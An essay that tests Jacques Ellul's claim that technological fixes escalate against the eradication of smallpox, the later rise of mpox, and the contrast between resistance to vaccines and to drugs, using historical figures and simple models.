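# Technological fixes that solved problems without triggering escalation

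## The escalation thesis and what would count against it

A technological fix is a technical device or substitution that reduces a problem without first changing the habits or institutions behind it. A safer car is a fix for dangerous driving because it makes even a careless driver more likely to survive a crash. Some fixes have gone further and ended the problem. Vaccination eradicated smallpox. Oil companies stopped adding lead to petrol, and chemical firms found replacements for CFCs, the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

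The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) held that technical solutions create problems that call for further technical solutions, so that the total burden grows. If this claim, the escalation thesis, is right, fixes that solve a problem without triggering escalation should be rare or even impossible. Scholars still take the thesis seriously. Elwell (2026) reports in *Technique and Control*, a book on Ellul's sociology, that Google Scholar lists 98 citations of Ellul's main work for 1989 and 352 for 2020, though he warns that a citation may be only a passing mention.

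Does the end of smallpox refute Ellul? That depends on what exactly he claimed, and his text supports more than one answer.

### Ellul's argument

Ellul published *La Technique* in 1954. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that hardly anyone in France reviewed it, and that it found its readers in the United States after the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it for translation. The English title, *The Technological Society* (1964), is a little misleading, because the book is only partly about machines. By "technique" Ellul meant all the methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reason to be as efficient as possible. The term covers physical technology, bureaucracies, filing systems, standardised school tests, and the habit of looking for the most efficient means to a goal.

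People have always had techniques in a weaker sense, such as striking a flint to get a spark. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, explains the contrast that Ellul drew. Older societies used their techniques in a few areas of life, seldom tried to perfect them, and fitted them to customs that they valued more. From about the end of the eighteenth century efficiency became the reason for choosing in one field after another. Ellul thought that from then on technique grew by a process he called self-augmentation. He often wrote about it as if technique were a creature with wants of its own. Heystee points out that he did not mean this literally, so it is fair to restate the argument in terms of what people do:

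1. People in a technical society settle practical questions by working out which method is most efficient. Once they have the answer, they have nothing left to decide. (Ellul called this automatism.)
2. Methods chosen this way usually work, so people apply them more widely.
3. Techniques depend on one another, so a change in one disturbs others.
4. The disturbances are mostly technical problems, and only technique can resolve a technical problem.
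5. Every solution is a further application of technique and causes disturbances of its own. One development tends to raise several difficulties, so the process speeds up.

Technique therefore grows, whatever particular inventors, firms or governments may want.

In Ellul's own example, more productive factory machines required new commercial methods to keep them in use. Making and selling the extra goods drew people into cities, which needed planners, as well as mass amusements to make urban life bearable. Methods for balancing production against consumption followed, along with schools to train the workforce. In a newer example, Heystee says engineers developed image recognition and language processing because earlier computing had piled up more data than anyone could handle.

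The fourth step is easy to misquote. In the line "A technical problem demands a technical solution", from his closing chapter, Ellul is describing the principle technicians act on when they try to control technical change. His own view was gloomier. He wrote that the better the machinery for escaping natural necessity, the more people fall under artificial necessities, and he counted the victory over hunger as an example. People who no longer fear a bad harvest depend instead on everything that keeps them supplied with food.

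The fifth step needs more support than Ellul gave it. Suppose that each solved problem leaves behind, on average, *m* new problems that are equally serious. After *n* rounds, one problem has become *m*ⁿ problems. Ten rounds produce 1,024 problems if *m* is 2, but only about a thousandth of a problem if *m* is one half. The thesis therefore depends on whether *m* is above 1, and a string of examples cannot establish an average. Seriousness also matters, because a society that replaces a plague with a filing system still has one problem, but a much less serious one.

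Ellul's account of causes is also open to doubt. He wrote that "the preceding technical situation alone is determinative", and explicitly ruled out economic and social conditions and education. Even Elwell, a sympathetic reader, thinks Ellul played down the part of governments and firms. Elwell's example is the early electronic computer, which the Allies wanted in the Second World War for calculating artillery fire. A follower of Ellul can answer that artillery and war departments are technique too. That sort of answer is always available, which is a difficulty for the thesis.

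### Three readings

The strictest reading of the thesis is that every fix escalates. Elwell comes close to it when he summarises Ellul's later book *The Technological System* (1980) as holding that "each successful application of technique creates new problems". A single fix would refute this reading if the harm stayed away, people could stop working on it, and the fix caused no new harm of comparable size. Ellul probably did not hold the strictest reading. According to Heystee, he admitted that progress sometimes stalls in some fields, and treated the stalls as exceptions to a general acceleration. The strictest reading is still worth testing, because it is the only one that would justify rejecting a proposed fix without looking at the details.

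On a more cautious reading, Ellul means that fixes *tend* to escalate. The end of smallpox does not refute this claim, just as one healthy old smoker does not disprove the risks of tobacco. To test it, someone would have to list fixes when they were adopted, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and follow them all for decades. If most of the problems stayed solved, or if the new burdens added up to less than the old ones, there would be no such tendency. Famous successes cannot settle the question because people remember them for having succeeded, and the famous disasters that critics of technology rely on are selected in the same way. Individual cases can still show the conditions under which a fix avoids escalation, which is more useful than the average to someone deciding about a particular fix.

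On the third reading, the claim is that the technical system as a whole grows even when one problem ends. This reading fits Ellul's text best, because he insisted that separate techniques form a single whole. On this view he could accept the end of smallpox, since the people, money and methods freed by one success go into the next project. Refuting him here would take two kinds of evidence. The first is a measure of the total technical burden that stayed flat or fell for decades in a society that kept solving its problems by technical means. The second is evidence that the growth followed population, wealth or war instead of earlier technical problems, which would mean that technique was growing but not augmenting itself.

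But there is no agreed measure of the total. It could count hours of upkeep, pages of regulation, or the share of income spent on repairing the effects of earlier inventions. The New Atlantis notes that critics have argued since the book appeared about whether Ellul's totality exists in any meaningful sense. Even if it does exist and grow, its growth would not necessarily count against any given fix. *In and Out of Control*, a philosophical study of Ellul's theory, argues that *self-augmentation* and *domination* are separable. It holds that one can keep the idea of an uncontrollable, self-augmenting process while dropping Ellul's belief that efficiency is the essence of technique, and that without this belief there are no grounds for saying that technique imposes a particular set of values.

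### Treaties and registers are technique too

Ellul's best protection against counterexamples is the breadth of his definition of technique, which covers any rational method for reaching a goal, including treaty secretariats, registers and surveillance systems. Suppose governments ended a problem by signing a treaty, keeping registers and sending inspectors to look for the last cases. On his definition, this wouldn't show that politics and administration can bring a technical problem to a close, because the governments used more technique to solve it and were left with some extra apparatus.

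Ellul published the wide definition in 1954, so it is not an excuse invented after the event. He also considered the conquest of disease in his last chapter, which discusses forecasts for the year 2000 by American and Russian scientists, printed in the Paris weekly *L'Express* in 1960. The scientists foresaw an end to disease and famine, together with universal hygienic inspection and control. Ellul's main complaint was that they had not asked how a society would achieve all this. He thought only a totalitarian dictatorship could do it. Events could refute this claim, but the end of one disease without such a regime does not, because he meant all the forecasts together, including synthetic food and controlled reproduction.

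The broader thesis is harder to test. At a conference on technology in Santa Barbara in 1962, Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested that Ellul's notion of technique was too broad. The possible outcomes of a fix show the problem. If a fix fails and needs another fix, that is escalation. If it works but needs permanent upkeep, people have become dependent on technique. If it works and the upkeep ends, the success adds to the prestige of organised method. If none of these outcomes would count against the thesis, it gives no reason to expect one over another and can't help a health minister decide whether to pay for a vaccination campaign.

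The objection is sound, but it supports only the first of the escalation thesis's two claims, that technical problems receive technical answers. The second is that those answers increase the total burden. Ellul counts any organised and effective response as technique, which makes the first claim true almost by definition but doesn't support the second. If officials keep a register for twenty years and then close it, the register counts as technique, but the work of keeping it has ended. A critic can therefore accept Ellul's definition, count the clerks, inspectors and treaty meetings as part of the burden of the fix, and check whether that burden grows.

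No tally of harm and cost can refute one part of Ellul's case. He held that technique accepts only technical standards of judgement, and such a tally is itself a technical standard. A person saved from smallpox by an efficient bureaucracy still lives under one, and may have lost something the tally doesn't measure. This is a serious complaint, but it is about freedom and what people live for. It would stand even if every problem that technique had solved stayed solved, so it doesn't support the claim that solved problems return in a new form.

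### Weinberg's case for the fix

Alvin Weinberg, director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, made the classic defence of technological fixes. He coined the phrase in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). A year later, in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966), he asked how far engineers could get around social problems with inventions that either removed the problem without changing anyone's attitudes or made it easier to resolve. He reasoned that a social problem exists because many individuals behave badly, and persuading them all is slow, whereas a technical project depends on far fewer decisions. His favourite new example was the contraceptive coil, which a woman has to decide on only once, whereas taking the pill requires fresh resolve every day. Weinberg was more open about the weaknesses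 of fixes than his reputation suggests. He called them "incomplete and metastable" and said that they tend to replace one social problem with another. His main illustration was the hydrogen bomb, which he credited with a fragile peace. To steady that peace he proposed civil defence, and then nuclear plants for desalting seawater in troubled dry regions, at some $4 billion a year. This series of fixes is a strong example of Ellul's thesis. Weinberg conceded that technology would never replace social engineering, and claimed only that fixes give reformers more options and more time.

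### Remaining harm and yearly effort

So Weinberg and Ellul agreed that fixes leave problems behind. They disagreed about whether the remaining problems are smaller than the original ones, which one can try to measure by following two quantities over the years. The first is the remaining harm, in a unit that suits the case, such as deaths, poisonings or lost cattle. The second is the yearly effort needed to hold the harm down, meaning the money, labour and organisation that people must spend on the problem beyond what they would spend anyway. The effort needed can differ from the effort actually made, because governments sometimes keep paying for a programme that they could safely close, and sometimes close one that they still need.

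These two quantities distinguish three outcomes. In a *bounded success*, the original harm stays low after the fix, and the effort needed to keep it low falls towards zero. In a *maintained success*, the harm stays low only while a roughly constant effort continues. In a *treadmill*, new fixes must keep coming just to hold the harm where it is, because the target or the users adapt. For example, insects evolve resistance to a poison, or drivers with better brakes go faster.

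The figures below are invented for illustration. Harm starts at 100 in each case, and effort is the amount needed in that year.

| Year | Bounded success: harm | Bounded success: effort | Maintained success: harm | Maintained success: effort | Treadmill: harm | Treadmill: effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 25 | 40 | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 35 |
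| 30 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The three fixes have identical figures in year 10, so an observer with only those figures could not tell them apart. After year 40, another forty years of the bounded success would require no effort. The maintained success would require 800 units of effort, and the treadmill more than 3,200, because its yearly effort is already 80 and still rising.

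A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if people stopped, and what would happen if they merely repeated last year's work. After a bounded success they can stop, and the harm stays at zero. With a maintained success the harm returns if they stop, but the same routine, year after year, is enough to hold it at 5. On a treadmill even a faithful repetition lets the harm rise, because last year's device no longer works so well. (For this reason a treadmill need not show up as rising expenditure. The budget can stay level while engineers have to invent something new each time.)

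A single bounded success refutes the universal reading. Strictly speaking, so does a maintained success, because its burden stays constant rather than growing. But Ellul's point about dependence is still fair in that case, since people have to keep up the maintenance or the harm returns. The pattern he predicted is the treadmill, in which the burden keeps growing.

The two curves can mislead if they follow only the original harm. In a *regrettable substitution*, people replace a harmful substance with another that turns out to do harm of its own. Suppose the old substance caused 100 units of harm and now causes none. If its replacement causes 30, the fix has reduced the harm but not ended the problem. If the replacement causes 120, the fix has made matters worse, even though the curve for the original harm falls to zero. Promoters of fixes are prone to this oversight. *The Future for Fixing*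 (Johnston, 2020) lists a narrow focus on an immediate, local problem and a neglect of possible harms to others among the typical features of a technological fix. The replacement therefore needs its own pair of curves, and the fix should be judged by the combined harm from both substances.

Testing the escalation thesis requires a limit on which consequences count against a fix. Someone whom a vaccine saves may live another sixty years, drive a car and burn a good deal of fuel. If all of that counts against the vaccine, the tally for any fix will never be complete, and the universal reading will hold only because of how the effects were counted. A workable rule is to count the harm done by the device or its replacement, together with the work of running and policing them, but not whatever people later do with longer lives. Ellul would have rejected this rule, since he denied that anyone can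 separate a technique from its effects, or one technique from the rest. But on that principle nobody could ever say what burdens a particular fix had created, and so nobody could say that those burdens had grown.

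## Smallpox: a disease ended by vaccination

Smallpox, caused by the variola virus, began with fever and then covered the face and limbs with deep blisters. It killed up to 30% of those who caught it, according to the World Health Organization (WHO), and *40 Years without Smallpox* puts deaths in the twentieth century at 300 million. A vaccine existed throughout that century. In 1796 the English physician Edward Jenner proposed protecting people by giving them cowpox, a related disease of cattle, and later claimed that his method could rid the world of smallpox.

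Jenner was right that vaccination could end smallpox, but ending it took more than 175 years. *Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner et al., 1988), a history published by WHO, reports that by the 1950s industrialised countries had eliminated the disease within their borders, but travellers kept bringing it back. Health officials there therefore went on vaccinating whole populations and checking certificates at the border. The book also reports that in most developing countries few people had been successfully vaccinated, and the disease spread more or less unchecked. The rich countries had what the previous section called a maintained success, and could stop working on smallpox only once it was gone from everywhere else.

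### The campaign, 1967 to 1980

In 1958 a Soviet delegate proposed a worldwide eradication programme to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states. The Assembly agreed in 1959 but set aside no special money. Over the next seven years WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working specifically on smallpox. In 1966, by a very narrow margin, the Assembly voted $2.4 million for an Intensified Programme, which began on 1 January 1967 and aimed to eradicate the disease within ten years. Smallpox was then endemic in 31 countries. Fenner and colleagues estimate that 10 to 15 million people caught it each year and that 1.5 to 2 million died.

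The campaign succeeded first in western and central Africa, where 17 of 21 countries were free of the disease within two years. Brazil, the last stronghold in the Americas, followed in April 1971. Refugees returning after the war of independence then carried smallpox back into Bangladesh, and an epidemic swept Botswana. Health workers stopped transmission in Pakistan in 1974 and in India, Nepal and Bangladesh in 1975. That left Ethiopia, where staff used helicopters to reach scattered settlements during a civil war. They contained the last outbreak there in August 1976, but the disease had crossed into Somalia. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maaow Maalin, in the coastal town of Merca, as *Smallpox Eradication: African Origin, African Solutions* recounts. The date was 26 October 1977, less than ten months after the target.

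The programme then had to prove that smallpox was gone. Health ministers would not give up vaccination on another country's word, and some governments were known to have concealed cases. WHO therefore sent independent commissions of scientists to each formerly endemic area, at least two years after its last known case, to judge whether local surveillance would have detected any remaining smallpox. In all, 22 commissions visited 63 countries. The World Health Assembly endorsed the finding of eradication in May 1980.

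### What made smallpox vulnerable

Fenner and colleagues list the features that helped, and several of them are easier to appreciate beside a disease that lacks them.

Variola infected only humans, so once the last chain of infection broke, the virus had no animal host from which to return. Yellow fever also lives in animals, so the book rates the prospects of eradicating it as nil with the technology of the time. People can also carry tuberculosis for years without knowing it, but no one carried variola this way.

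The smallpox rash was so distinctive that villagers could recognise it, and people infected without symptoms did not pass the disease on. Searchers could therefore find everyone who was spreading it by looking for the rash. Polio paralyses perhaps one infected person in a thousand, so the virus can spread far before anyone notices it.

Nearly all smallpox survivors were immune for life, and vaccination protected people for years. Earlier vaccine had often spoiled in hot climates, but by 1967 manufacturers could supply a freeze-dried version that withstood heat, and one dose was enough. The oral polio vaccine, by contrast, needs refrigeration almost until it is used, and at least three doses. The bifurcated needle, a small steel rod that held a drop of vaccine between two prongs, made vaccination easy to teach. By the end of 1971, good vaccine and the new needle had cleared smallpox from all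 but three countries in eastern and southern Africa, even though some of the countries cleared had poorly run programmes.

Fenner and colleagues think this combination is unique among human infections and warn against using the campaign as a template. They add that even with these advantages, several national programmes only just succeeded, sometimes because of political luck.

### How many people must be immune

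The original plan was to vaccinate so many people that the virus would run out of victims. The number required depends on how contagious the disease is. Epidemiologists write *R*₀ for the average number of people whom one patient infects in a population where nobody is immune. Suppose now that a fraction *v* of the population is immune, and that people mix at random. Of the *R*₀ people whom the patient would have infected, a fraction *v* can't catch the disease, so the patient infects only *R*₀(1 − *v*). If this number is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The condition is therefore

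*R*₀(1 − *v*) < 1, or, rearranged, *v* > 1 − 1/*R*₀.

*Estimating the medical capacity required to administer mass prophylaxis*, a Korean study of emergency planning, gives smallpox an *R*₀ of 3.5 to 7. If *R*₀ is 5, the share of people who must be immune to stop the spread is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. The share is 71% if *R*₀ is 3.5 and 86% if it is 7. Not everyone has to be immune, because each immune person also shields others.

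The formula gives the share of people who must be immune. A larger share must be vaccinated, because vaccination doesn't always work. If it works in nine people out of ten, reaching 80% immunity means vaccinating 89% of the population. If it works in fewer than eight out of ten, even vaccinating everybody would fall short. The plan could therefore have failed without a vaccine that survived the heat.

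WHO's experts asked countries to vaccinate at least 80% of their people, which happens to match the threshold for an *R*₀ of 5. This was enough in some countries but not in others. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a study of what malaria campaigns might learn from smallpox, describes a 1969 survey of Central Java, which found that vaccinators had reached more than 95% of the province's 23 million people. On the formula, with an *R*₀ of 5 and a vaccine that always works, each patient should have infected an average of 0.25 other people, and smallpox should have vanished within weeks. Yet the province recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all of them among people the vaccinators had missed.

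The weak point is the assumption of random mixing. Five per cent of 23 million is more than a million people, and they were probably not spread evenly over the province. People whom vaccinators miss tend to live near one another, in remote hamlets or among migrants. In a village where only 40% are immune, a patient infects 5 × 0.6 = 3 others, regardless of the provincial average. The experts responded by raising the target to 100%, which critics scorned as impossible. The new target also led teams under pressure to report high totals to vaccinate schoolchildren again and again, because they were easy to find, while the number of missed people changed little.

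### Finding cases and vaccinating around them

The American epidemiologist William Foege worked in the smallpox campaign in western and central Africa, which had five years to end transmission in 20 countries. In *Confronting emerging infections*, Foege (1998) recalls that the teams switched from mass vaccination to surveillance and containment after a year and a half, and still reached zero cases on time and under budget. Under the new strategy, teams looked for patients, isolated them, traced the people they had met, vaccinated those people and their neighbours, and then watched for new cases.

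The threshold still applies under this method, but to far fewer people. If a patient would otherwise infect five others, the team has to prevent more than four of those five infections for the chain to die out. It can do this by protecting the people around that patient, without knowing who else in the province has had the vaccine. Outbreaks also helped teams locate the missed clusters that had caused mass vaccination to fail.

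Timing also helped. People usually fell ill 10 to 12 days after infection, and vaccination within three days of exposure generally still protected them, according to the British inquiry chaired by Shooter (1980), *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*. A team that acted quickly could therefore prevent illness in people who had already been exposed. The African campaign had also found that smallpox spread more slowly than most experts believed.

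All of this was hard work. In India, national and state officials needed a lot of persuading to stop relying on mass vaccination. At one point, more than 150,000 field workers there were looking for smallpox, and village searches found thousands of unrecorded outbreaks. Staff sometimes made small payments to families of beggars with smallpox so that they could afford to stay in isolation, and accountants questioned these payments.

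Containment's share of the credit is harder to determine. *Surveillance and Control Measures during Smallpox Outbreaks* (Kerrod, Geddes and colleagues, 2005) reviewed past outbreaks and concluded that targeted measures had worked and should be considered as an alternative to mass vaccination. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* simulated outbreaks in a community of 10,000. With mass vaccination at 2% of the population a day, an average of 47.7 people died. Adding 20 vaccinations a day around known cases cut that average to 20.1. In the same model, mass vaccination alone could also stop an outbreak if it was fast enough, though it used more vaccine. The campaign never tested either method alone. WHO's plan combined the two from the beginning, and in many places containment teams worked among people already partly protected by earlier vaccination.

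### What it cost and what it saved

Fenner and colleagues estimate that the campaign cost about $298 million from 1967 to 1979, or $23 million a year. International contributors gave $98 million, roughly twice the forecast, and the endemic countries are thought to have spent about $200 million of their own. By comparison, Fenner and colleagues estimate that smallpox cost the world more than $1,350 million in 1967 alone.

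The yearly cost in that comparison is uncertain. About $1,000 million of it is lost production, extrapolated from an Indian study that valued each death at roughly $825. The figure of $350 million for industrialised countries is also partly guesswork, because only the United States had counted its costs properly. Even without lost production, though, the entire campaign cost less than one more year of the disease, since vaccination and patient care in developing countries and prevention in industrialised ones came to around $420 million a year.

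The United States had no smallpox in 1968, but keeping the disease out still cost $150 million that year, including lost working days and delays to shipping. Doctors gave 14.2 million vaccinations, and complications from the vaccine killed nine people.

Smallpox deaths fell from at least 1.5 million a year to none. After eradication, governments ended routine vaccination, closed smallpox wards and stopped asking travellers for vaccination certificates. The vaccine did not start a treadmill, because the virus did not evolve a way round it. The previous section suggested asking what would happen if people stopped using a fix. Routine smallpox vaccination stopped more than forty years ago, and the disease has not returned. This also counts against Ellul's point about dependence, because a child born today does not need vaccination to stay free of smallpox.

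### The virus in the laboratory

Smallpox killed one more person after the last natural case. Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, fell ill on 11 August 1978, ten months after that case, and died on 11 September. She worked one floor above a laboratory that held smallpox virus. Her doctors at first took the rash for a reaction to a drug. Her mother caught the disease and recovered. Nobody else caught it, because health officials quickly traced, isolated and vaccinated Parker's contacts.

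Shooter and his fellow investigators suggested several ways the virus might have reached her but came to no definite conclusion. A court later dismissed a prosecution of the university, and the route of infection remains unexplained. In a similar accident earlier, in 1973, an infection that began in a London laboratory killed two people.

After 1977 laboratories were the only known source of the virus, so destroying their stocks was the obvious response. Governments reduced the known stocks to two collections, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one at the VECTOR institute in Koltsovo, Russia. In 1996 the World Health Assembly decided that both should be destroyed in June 1999. In 1999 it instead authorised "temporary retention" until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003), and in 2002 it extended the permission. Further reviews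 followed in 2011 and 2019. In 2024 the Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus, and the next review is due by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

Supporters of retention say that researchers need live virus to develop treatments. WHO's advisory committee took this view in a January 2024 WHO report, adding that the world's preparations against smallpox were still inadequate and that new antiviral drugs would take a long time. Opponents suspect that the research now continues for its own sake. The People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, written with two other campaigning groups, argued that the essential work was nearly finished, so the number of projects should have been falling towards zero, but it was rising. In 2014 The Independent reported that the conflict over Ukraine was likely to make the United States and Russia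 each doubt that the other would destroy all its stocks. WHO also notes that advances in biotechnology bring new risks as well as benefits. Because somebody might recreate the virus, destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee its absence.

The upkeep is modest but has no end date. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list 15 visits to the two laboratories between March 2009 and May 2026, most lasting about a week. Some governments also hold smallpox vaccine in case of an accident or an attack, and a WHO group is revising the advice on how to use it, according to WHO's *Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE)*. These precautions guard against an unlikely but very serious event, since most people alive today have no immunity to smallpox. Eradication removed the everyday harm, but because it also ended vaccination, an escape would be more dangerous now than in 1970.

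### Mpox and the loss of immunity

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is a more difficult problem. Its virus is related to variola and lives in African wild animals, and smallpox vaccination protects against it. In 1978 Shooter knew of some thirty human cases and thought the virus spread too poorly to establish itself in people. The eradication programme had investigated and reached a similar view.

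Mpox increased after vaccination ended. *Emergence of Monkeypox as the Most Important Orthopoxvirus Infection in Humans* reports that Rimoin and colleagues (2010) found a twentyfold rise in incidence in the Democratic Republic of the Congo when they compared their active search for cases from 2005 to 2007 with WHO's surveillance from 1981 to 1986. By 2010, only about a quarter of the country's people had a vaccination scar. Loss of immunity was one of four explanations for the rise, and all four may have contributed. Better reporting could account for some of the rise, since the country began counting suspected cases around 2000. *The changing epidemiology of human monkeypox*, a systematic review, suggests that better reporting does not account for all of it, because cases in Nigeria also rose sharply, from 3 in the 1970s to 181 in 2017–2019.

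In 2001, Hutin, Williams and colleagues, in *Outbreak of human monkeypox, Democratic Republic of Congo, 1996 to 1997*, described mpox as unable to sustain its spread among people. But in 2022 the virus spread through sexual contact in many countries that had never reported it, and WHO declared an international emergency, which it lifted in May 2023. It declared another in August 2024, after a resurgence centred on the Congo, and lifted it in September 2025. ABC Color's *La tendencia a la baja de la mpox en África muestra avances* (2026) reported that confirmed cases in Africa rose from 19,713 in 2024 to 41,772 in 2025, as counted by Africa CDC, the continent's public health agency. (WHO's figure for 2024 is lower, at 14,669.) Monthly cases peaked above 6,000 in May 2025 and were well under 1,000 by December.

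Mpox has not gone away. In July 2026, 32 countries reported 1,370 confirmed cases and seven deaths (Nairametrics, *WHO says Africa accounts for 75% of mpox cases*, 2026). The largest current outbreak, in Madagascar, had reached 3,436 confirmed cases and 22 deaths by mid-August (allAfrica, *11 African Countries Record 1,153 Mpox Cases in Six Weeks*, 2026). In late August, international agencies launched a permanent stockpile of mpox vaccine.

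The rise of mpox fits Ellul's argument well. Vaccination ended smallpox, so officials stopped vaccinating, which allowed a second disease to spread that now needs vaccines and a stockpile of its own. *Human monkeypox* (Shah, Molani and Shabbir, 2023) calls mpox "an unintended consequence of smallpox eradication" in its subtitle. Mpox is older than the eradication campaign, and the smallpox vaccine had been holding it back as a side benefit, so someone defending the fix might object to blaming it for mpox. But the rise is still partly a result of the way the fix ended, and it seems fairer to count it against the fix.

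Mpox kills far fewer people than smallpox did. Between January 2022 and July 2026 countries reported 529 deaths among confirmed mpox cases, or about 115 a year. Many deaths go unconfirmed. Africa CDC's broader count, which includes suspected cases, was 2,180 deaths in the two years from the start of 2024, or roughly 1,100 a year. Even that is less than a thousandth of the smallpox toll in 1967. The difference in cost is smaller. In April 2025 Africa CDC and WHO said that Africa needed more than $220 million for its mpox response, not far below the cost of the whole smallpox campaign, though a dollar in the 1970s bought several times as much.

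Continuing vaccination would also have caused deaths. Developing countries were giving about 500 million smallpox vaccinations a year in 1967. At the American death rate of 1968, nine deaths in 14.2 million vaccinations, that many would kill about 300 people a year. The estimate is crude, because the risk varied with age and with whether someone had been vaccinated before. But it suggests that giving everyone the old vaccine indefinitely might have killed about as many people as mpox does now.

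These figures contradict the strictest reading of the escalation thesis, because smallpox has not returned, even without further vaccination, and nothing of comparable size has replaced it. Only a large laboratory escape would change that conclusion, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely one is. Some work continues at a steady level, for two unrelated reasons. Inspections continue because governments have chosen to keep the virus, and mpox will need work for as long as wild animals carry it. During the Congolese outbreak of 1996–97, Hutin and colleagues found antibodies to this family of viruses in a quarter of the 59 animals they caught, most of them squirrels.

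## Why vaccines seldom provoke resistance and drugs often do

No strain of smallpox that could spread among vaccinated people ever emerged, which is one reason the eradication campaign succeeded. By contrast, doctors could prescribe penicillin widely by 1946, and by 1948 most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that infects wounds, from one British hospital were resistant to it, according to Kennedy and Read (2018), in *Why the evolution of vaccine resistance is less of a concern*. Chemists altered penicillin to withstand the bacterial enzyme that destroyed it, and found other antibiotics that worked differently, but bacteria became resistant to those too. Researchers therefore have to keep finding new antibiotics just to cure the infections that the old ones used to cure. Kennedy and Read estimate that resistance costs the United States alone about $20 billion a year and adds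 about 8 million days in hospital.

Vaccines and drugs both hold back microbes that multiply inside the body, so both give a large advantage to any mutant that survives them. Drugs mostly treat bacteria, while the best-known vaccines protect against viruses, but this difference doesn't seem to explain why drugs fare worse. Influenza and herpes viruses evolved resistance to antiviral drugs within a few years of the drugs' approval, and several vaccines against bacteria have lasted for decades without any known resistance.

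### Acting early, and on many targets

The biologists Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, attributed the difference to when vaccines and drugs act and how many parts of the microbe they target.

Most infections begin with a small number of microbes, which multiply for hours or days before the person feels ill. Patients usually take a drug only once they feel ill, when the microbes are numerous, include many mutants and can already spread to other people. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks the microbes from the start. In experiments on rodents, vaccination cut the peak number of tuberculosis bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000. In monkeys, it cut the amount of measles virus by a factor of at least 1,000.

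Early action also makes slight resistance less useful to a microbe. When a patient starts treatment late, a slightly resistant strain survives a little longer than the others, so it has more time to infect someone else. In a vaccinated person, even that strain may never become numerous enough to spread.

A drug often blocks one step in one chemical process, while a vaccine usually trains the immune system to recognize several of the microbe's proteins. Antibodies can bind to each protein in several places. Researchers have found about 100 different antibodies in people who had just received a tetanus booster, and the set differed from person to person. A mutant that escaped one person's antibodies might therefore fail against the next person's.

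### The chance that a resistant mutant exists

Suppose that each new copy of a microbe has a small probability *μ* of carrying a mutation that makes it resistant. The chance that none of *N* copies carries it is (1 − *μ*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *μ*)ᴺ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−*μN*) when *μ* is small.

If resistance takes two independent mutations, each with probability *μ*, then *μ*² replaces *μ* in the formula. As an illustration, assume that *μ* is one in 100 million, and that there are 100,000 microbes in a vaccinated person and 1 billion in a patient who starts taking a drug after falling ill. (This 10,000-fold difference is within the range found for tuberculosis.) The chance that a person carries a resistant mutant is as follows.

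| Mutations needed | 100,000 microbes | 1 billion microbes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 99.995% |
| Two | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10 million |

Health services treat so many people that even a 0.1% chance matters. Among 100 million people exposed to the microbe, about 100,000 would harbour a resistant mutant even with early action, if one mutation were enough for resistance. With late action and two required mutations, about ten people would. With early action and two required mutations, there would be only a one in a thousand chance that anyone did. In Kennedy and Read's model, too, the two features together have a much stronger effect than either alone.

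These figures assume that no resistant strain is in circulation at the start, that every copy has the same chance of mutating, and that resistant mutants can survive. Squaring *μ* also assumes that the two mutations are independent and that both arise in the same copy. But microbes often acquire them one at a time. If one mutation gives partial protection, its carriers multiply during treatment, and once there are a billion of them, the chance that one acquires the other mutation is again 99.995%. *Heteroresistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* describes a patient, followed for up to nine years, whose bacteria became resistant in steps until hardly any of the standard drugs worked. Bacteria can also pick up a working resistance gene from other bacteria, which makes the mutation rate largely irrelevant.

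A new mutant strain may die out by chance while it is still rare. In *The speed of vaccination rollout and the risk of pathogen adaptation*, Gandon, Lambert and colleagues (2025) modelled the appearance, early survival and later spread of a strain that escapes a vaccine. They found that vaccinating people faster can reduce both the number of cases and the risk that such a strain takes over.

### Evidence on breadth and timing

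Measles and influenza offer a good test of whether many targets matter, because the two viruses mutate at similarly high rates. Influenza vaccines need regular updates, whereas the measles vaccine licensed in 1963 still works, and two doses give 97% protection, according to *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus*. *Co-dominant neutralizing epitopes make anti-measles immunity resistant to viral evolution* (Greaney, Welsh and Bloom, 2021) describes an experiment by Muñoz-Alía and colleagues that helps explain the difference. They altered eight binding sites on a measles surface protein, singly and in combination, and tested each altered virus against antibodies from human blood. They had to disable at least five sites before the antibodies lost much of their effect on that protein, and the virus functioned badly with so many changes. With influenza, one mutation can weaken the antibodies'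 effect tenfold or more.

Even if *μ* were as high as one in 100,000 for each measles site, all five mutations would occur together in only one copy in 10²⁵. The experiment measured antibodies in a laboratory and didn't track the virus's evolution among people, but its result matches what we would expect from the explanation. A mathematical model of influenza in *Vaccination accelerates the race of influenza virus against collective immunity* also supports this explanation. In the model, a vaccine with a narrow target sped up the virus's evolution and did little good, or even harm, while a broad one could work well and might drive the virus extinct.

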